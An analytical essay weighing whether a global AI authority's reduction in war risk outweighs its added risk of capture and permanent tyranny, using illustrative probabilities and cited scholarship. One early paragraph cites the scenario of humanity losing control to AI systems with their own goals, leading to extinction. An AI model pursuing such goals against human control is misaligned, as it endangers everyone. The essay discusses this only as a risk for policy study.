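Suppose an authority would cut the risk of devastation from 20 per cent to 5 and raise the risk of tyranny from 5 per cent to 12. If $L_D$ and $L_T$ are the losses from devastation and tyranny, the authority is worth having when $15L_D > 7L_T$, or when tyranny is less than about 2.1 times as bad as devastation. These numbers are invented, but they make it easier to see which assumptions matter.

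The formula leaves out some important risks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) assesses AI strategies against four dangers: war, lasting authoritarian rule, misuse of AI, and loss of control to AI systems with their own goals. According to the paper, building superintelligence soon would by default lead to loss of control, and then probably to human extinction. An authority that also cut the risk of losing control by 10 percentage points would be worth having unless tyranny was more than about 3.6 times as bad as war or loss of control. People who expect AI to escape human control therefore have a reason to accept an authority that others would reject.

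### How bad is each outcome?

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of humanity, now about 1.2 billion people. He deliberately set the threshold well below extinction because he thought that people who value living in a sovereign state might reasonably prefer a world government if the alternative was something as terrible as a nuclear holocaust. But the survivors of such a war might rebuild, so "devastation" covers both a disaster from which humanity recovers in a century and one from which it never recovers.

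In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord divides existential catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse of civilization, and inescapable dystopia. Permanent tyranny counts as one, but a war that killed a billion people does not if civilization later recovered. For someone who cares mostly about the very long future, the comparison between war and tyranny therefore depends heavily on how likely it is that civilization would never recover from a war.

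Suppose extinction and permanent tyranny each count as a loss of 100, and a war or tyranny from which humanity recovers counts as a loss of 5. If one devastating war in ten caused extinction, the average loss from war would be 14.5. If half of all lasting tyrannies were permanent, the average loss from tyranny would be 52.5, or 3.6 times as much. With these averages, the authority in the first example would do more harm than good. If half of devastating wars, rather than one in ten, caused extinction, the average losses would be equal and the authority would be clearly worthwhile.

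Most wars would probably not end humanity. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, think that even a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, with their present arsenals, would be unlikely to cause a nuclear winter severe enough for extinction. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord guessed that ruling out war between great powers would remove perhaps a tenth of the existential risk over the coming century. He puts the total risk at about one in six, so a tenth is about 1.7 percentage points. On that estimate, an authority that prevented every great-power war but added 2 points to the risk of permanent tyranny would leave the long-term future slightly worse off. Ord's figure might be too low for a world in which AI had made first strikes safe, since he was not specifically considering that case.

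People who care mainly about everyone alive today would compare the risks differently, because a billion deaths would be an immense loss to them whether or not civilization recovered. Tyranny can also kill on that scale. The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years, according to *Stable totalitarianism*, a research article from the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours. A world regime that killed the same share would kill about 2 billion people. But most dictatorships kill a far smaller share of their subjects, and whoever captured an AI authority might not want to kill anyone.

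The comparison between extinction and permanent tyranny also depends on population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy about how many people exist and how well they live. Greaves (2023) explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that extinction looks enormously bad on the "totalist" view, which adds up the lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives. Suppose a free future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0. If people under a permanent tyranny had poor lives that were still worth living, their future might be worth 20, so tyranny would be a smaller loss than extinction. For tyranny to be more than 2.1 times as bad as extinction, their future would have to be worth less than about −110, which means that the total harm of living under it would exceed the total good of a free future.

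Other moral views make extinction look less bad by comparison. "Person-affecting" views, which focus on how events affect particular people, have less clear implications for people who never come to exist. On views that prioritize preventing suffering, extinction may not be bad at all, but a tyranny that lasted for thousands of years could be the worst outcome imaginable. Greaves notes that people who doubt that extinction would be a huge catastrophe may still think a permanent totalitarian takeover would be one. 80,000 Hours says such a takeover could be as bad as extinction or worse.

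### How permanent is "permanent"?

Past tyrannies are a poor guide to how long one with advanced AI would last. The Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years, and the Soviet regime lasted less than 80. A world regime that lasted a century would take up a tiny part of the million years that Ord thinks humanity might have left if it survives as long as a typical species, but it would cover the rest of most living people's lives.

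Greaves points out that someone living just after an AI-assisted takeover would not know for certain whether the new regime was permanent, even if it looked that way. Planners have even less evidence before an authority exists. They have to consider the chance that a captured authority would last, which depends partly on whether it had an AI able to enforce its rule.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a global totalitarian regime that could be overthrown, but only with a very unlikely revolution. Humanity would technically keep its potential but lose most of the value it could expect from the future. For example, if people had a 1 per cent chance of ever escaping from a regime that made life worthless, about 99 per cent of that value would be gone. A constitutional right to leave a global authority is therefore little comfort if members almost certainly couldn't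 leave in practice.

### Tyranny without an authority

The first example assumes a 5 per cent risk of tyranny if nobody creates an authority. The risk could be much higher, because Forethought argues that the winner of an AI race might end up ruling the world. 80,000 Hours thinks the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future may be for a totalitarian group to take over a great power and entrench itself there. That would not require a global institution.

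The table keeps the risk of tyranny with an authority at 12 per cent and changes only the risk of tyranny without one. The authority still cuts the risk of devastation by 15 percentage points.

| Risk of tyranny without an authority | Change caused by the authority | The authority is worth having |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7 points higher | Unless tyranny is over 2.1 times as bad as devastation |
| 9% | 3 points higher | Unless tyranny is over 5 times as bad |
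| 12% | None | However bad tyranny is |
| 15% | 3 points lower | However bad tyranny is |

A global authority can reduce the risks of both war and tyranny if an AI race carries a high enough risk of dictatorship. Partly for this reason, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* argues that no single country should control superintelligence. Sharing control lowers the risk of dictatorship, but the joint project's monopoly on AGI would remove competitors who might have resisted a dictatorship.

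The risk of tyranny without an authority depends mostly on the speed of AI progress. If one project could turn a lead of a few months into world domination, the lower rows of the table are plausible. If progress is slow and other countries keep their nuclear deterrents, no winner could rule the world, and even the top row may be too high. But slow progress would also make a safe first strike less likely, so the authority would have less to prevent. The case for an authority is therefore strongest when the risk of a dictator without one is highest.

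### How long should an authority last?

Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, argues that "the probability of a nuclear war" makes no sense unless it refers to a specific period, such as a year. The same is true of capture. If the risk of capture is $c$ a year, the risk over $n$ years is

$$1-(1-c)^n.$$

A risk of 0.2 per cent a year adds up to about 3 per cent over 15 years and 33 per cent over 200. An authority that looks safe as an emergency measure can therefore be very dangerous if it becomes permanent.

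However, the risk of war also adds up. Suppose it is 1 per cent a year without an authority and 0.25 per cent with one. The table shows the total risks over 50 years if the danger lasts throughout, and if it ends after 15 years, for example because submarines have become easy to hide again. The table leaves out the risk of tyranny without an authority.

| Authority | War, if the danger lasts 50 years | War, if the danger ends after 15 years | Capture |
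|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 14% | 0% |
| Lasts 15 years | 32% | 4% | 3% |
| Lasts 50 years | 12% | 4% | 10% |

If the danger is temporary, keeping the authority for another 35 years adds about 7 percentage points to the risk of capture and prevents no wars. If the danger persists, those extra years reduce the risk of war by about 20 percentage points, and giving up the authority would be a mistake unless tyranny is at least about three times as bad as war. A temporary authority therefore relies on people using the time to make the world safer.

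The danger might also come back worse. Davidson's warning about Plan A applies here, because a race that resumed with far more computing power could move much faster. If the annual risk of war rose to 2 per cent after the authority closed, the total risk over 50 years would be about 53 per cent, higher than if nobody had created the authority. A good plan for a temporary authority would set conditions that had to be met before it ended, like those Scher and colleagues suggest, instead of relying only on a date.

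A time limit also does little to protect a joint AGI project from capture if most of the risk comes in the project's first months. Time limits suit an inspectorate better, because it is likely to gain power gradually.

### The case against concentrating power

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok rejects the idea that governments must choose between safety and freedom. In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, he argues that a global surveillance state would probably increase the risk of catastrophe, which would count against it even if safety were the only concern.

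His first reason is that a state has to stay in power before it can protect anyone. He thinks at least 15 per cent of people would probably strongly resent and resist a state that watched everybody and suppressed inventions. Killing them would itself meet Bostrom's definition of devastation. The state would also have a reason to blame unpopular groups for its failures, and it would want to stop harmless inventions that might create rivals, as merchants and industrialists once rivalled Europe's landowners. Humanity could then stagnate until a natural disaster destroyed it.

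The state would also need dangerous technology, such as Bostrom's global nuclear arsenal and AI that analyses recordings of everyone's behaviour. Tabarrok thinks a state with a monopoly on such tools would look for more of them. It could also use them in a civil war. The Thirty Years War and the American Civil War were among the deadliest conflicts of their time, and a nuclear explosion is as deadly in a civil war as in a war between countries.

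Finally, he doubts that a government able to reduce risk would do it. Governments could easily stop subsidizing farming that pollutes rivers and drains groundwater, but most don't, because the subsidies benefit small groups that care a lot about them. A world government would spread such costs over more taxpayers, and each voter would have less reason to pay attention.

In the first example, a government that failed to prevent wars within its territory might cut the risk of devastation only from 20 to 15 per cent. With the same 7-point rise in the risk of tyranny, that government would be worth having only if tyranny were less than about 0.7 times as bad as devastation, which few people who fear permanent tyranny would accept.

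Tabarrok's argument works much better against total surveillance than against a body that inspects large data centres, which would not need to suppress a resentful population unless its powers had grown enormously. He accepts that some international policing of risky technologies could be useful, and says that agreements and monitoring have already restrained nuclear weapons. When a reader suggested that unusually strong powers might be needed only for a dangerous period, Tabarrok replied that this works only if they can be reliably taken back. That is a fair test for any proposal, and kill switches and expiry dates do not clearly pass it.

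### The case for a world system of governance

Jebari and Adler, of the Institute for Futures Studies in Sweden, reach almost the opposite conclusion. They define a world system of governance as a set of global institutions that greatly reduces the risk of war between states, settles disputes using authority that people see as legitimate, and makes cooperation much easier. It could be a world state or a voluntary union of countries. They think such a system would lower the risk of extinction in three ways.

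Global governance would prevent great-power wars, the only wars likely to involve enough weapons to threaten everybody. It would also end the rivalry that makes countries careless in peacetime. The Soviet Union, for example, built a biological weapons programme that could produce up to 90 tons of weaponized smallpox, and in 1979 accidentally released anthrax. Jebari and Adler expect a similar rivalry to make AI more dangerous. Under global governance, countries could also cooperate against threats like pandemics, during which they now hoard supplies and withhold data.

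Jebari and Adler also answer an objection from the philosopher David Thorstad. He argued that a world government's incentive to prevent extinction might be about 20 times stronger than the US government's, because it would care about everyone, while the US government looks after only about 4 per cent of humanity. But he did not think this would be enough if the risk is very high. Jebari and Adler reply that the main benefit would come from countries behaving differently once they no longer need to fear one another, rather than from caring more. This fits the game between two frightened states.

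They argue for a long-lasting system because even a constant risk accumulates over time. If the chance of existential catastrophe stayed at one in six every century, it would reach 84 per cent over a thousand years. They also argue that such a system will probably emerge, citing theories that trade, democracy or the fear of nuclear weapons will bring countries together. The political scientist Alexander Wendt guessed that there would be a world state within about 200 years. That would probably be far too late to deal with a race to superintelligence that is already under way.

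Jebari and Adler say it is difficult to predict how much a world system of governance would reduce the risk. Their conclusion is also partly true by definition, because a system that failed to reduce war would not count as a world system of governance. A real institution might fail to reduce war, as Tabarrok expects. And because they measure only extinction, a cruel world government that kept humanity alive for a million years would count as a success. They discuss whether the system would be stable but not whether it might be tyrannical, even though the stability that helps a good system could make a bad one permanent.

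They do mention a design that might avoid some of this danger, a federal arrangement proposed by the political scientist Daniel Deudney. Several authorities would have to agree before anyone could use the most destructive weapons, so countries would restrain each other's weapons without handing them all to one government. A similar division of control over AI might reassure Tabarrok more than a world state would, although it could act too slowly against a breakout.

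80,000 Hours thinks strong international institutions may be necessary to control dangerous technologies, but also that a totalitarian group could capture them, and it is unsure how to trade these off. It roughly estimates the risk of stable totalitarianism over the next century at below 1 per cent, partly because it expects people to resist. If that is right, an authority that tripled the risk would add less than 2 percentage points, compared with 7 in the first example. The smaller figure is close to the 1.7 points Ord's figures imply for great-power war. So for people who care mainly about the very long future, two of the better-known estimates do not clearly favour either side.

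### Can unmeasured probabilities guide policy?

Nobody has measured these probabilities. There has never been a world government or a superintelligence, so researchers can't count how often either leads to tyranny. Ord says in the interview with Fitch that scientists might want at least a thousand trials to measure a 1 per cent risk properly, but that people have to reason about existential risks from whatever evidence they have. He admits that this could lead institutions to overreact and protect humanity in ways that damage its future.

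Small changes to such estimates can make a large difference. One rough calculation multiplies a 10 per cent chance that AI will give somebody a decisive edge, a 3 per cent chance that the holder will be a totalitarian state, and a 1 per cent chance that the state can then entrench itself forever, which gives about 1 in 30,000. If each guess were three times as high, which would be hard to rule out, the result would be 27 times as high, or roughly 1 in 1,200.

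Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on these probabilities, because they make speculation look like measurement. A reader, Aryeh Englander, replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI would make things worse. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that numerical forecasts let people check who has been right about AI progress. Such checks are useful for predictions about the next few years, but nobody will be able to check a forecast of permanent tyranny in time to learn from it.

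Governments still have to choose even if they can't put numbers on the two risks. A rule against any step that could lead to disaster wouldn't help them, because creating an authority and refusing to create one could both lead to disaster. Sunstein (2003) makes this objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle, which he says lead "in no direction at all" because doing nothing is risky too. *Deep uncertainty and incommensurability* notes that people often have to act without a settled view of how good or bad the outcomes are, let alone how likely. Its examples include slowing down AI research.

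A more modest use of the formula is to compare different authorities and look for one that does well under many assumptions. For example, a narrow inspectorate might cut the risk of devastation less than a strong authority would, but be much harder to turn into a tyranny.

| | Devastation | Lasting tyranny | Better than no authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| No authority | 20% | 5% | |
| Narrow inspectorate | 10% | 7% | Unless tyranny is over 5 times as bad |
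| Strong authority | 5% | 12% | Unless tyranny is over 2.1 times as bad |

Moving from the inspectorate to the strong authority would cut the risk of devastation by 5 points and raise the risk of tyranny by 5. That would be worthwhile only if devastation were worse than tyranny. Anyone who thought tyranny was between one and five times as bad as devastation would prefer the inspectorate, so people with quite different values could agree on it.

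But they would have to be right that a narrow inspectorate works. If it could not restrain the great powers and cut the risk of devastation only to 19 per cent, it would be worthwhile only if tyranny was less than half as bad as devastation. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* also warns that powerful people might remove safeguards that got in their way, and that badly executed attempts to prevent a takeover could backfire.

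Governments could test some of these assumptions before committing themselves. They could hide chips and see whether inspectors found them, or run exercises in which officials had to decide whether to shut down a joint project on doubtful evidence. These tests would not produce a reliable probability of tyranny or war, but if a safeguard failed one, governments would have good reason to use a more pessimistic estimate.
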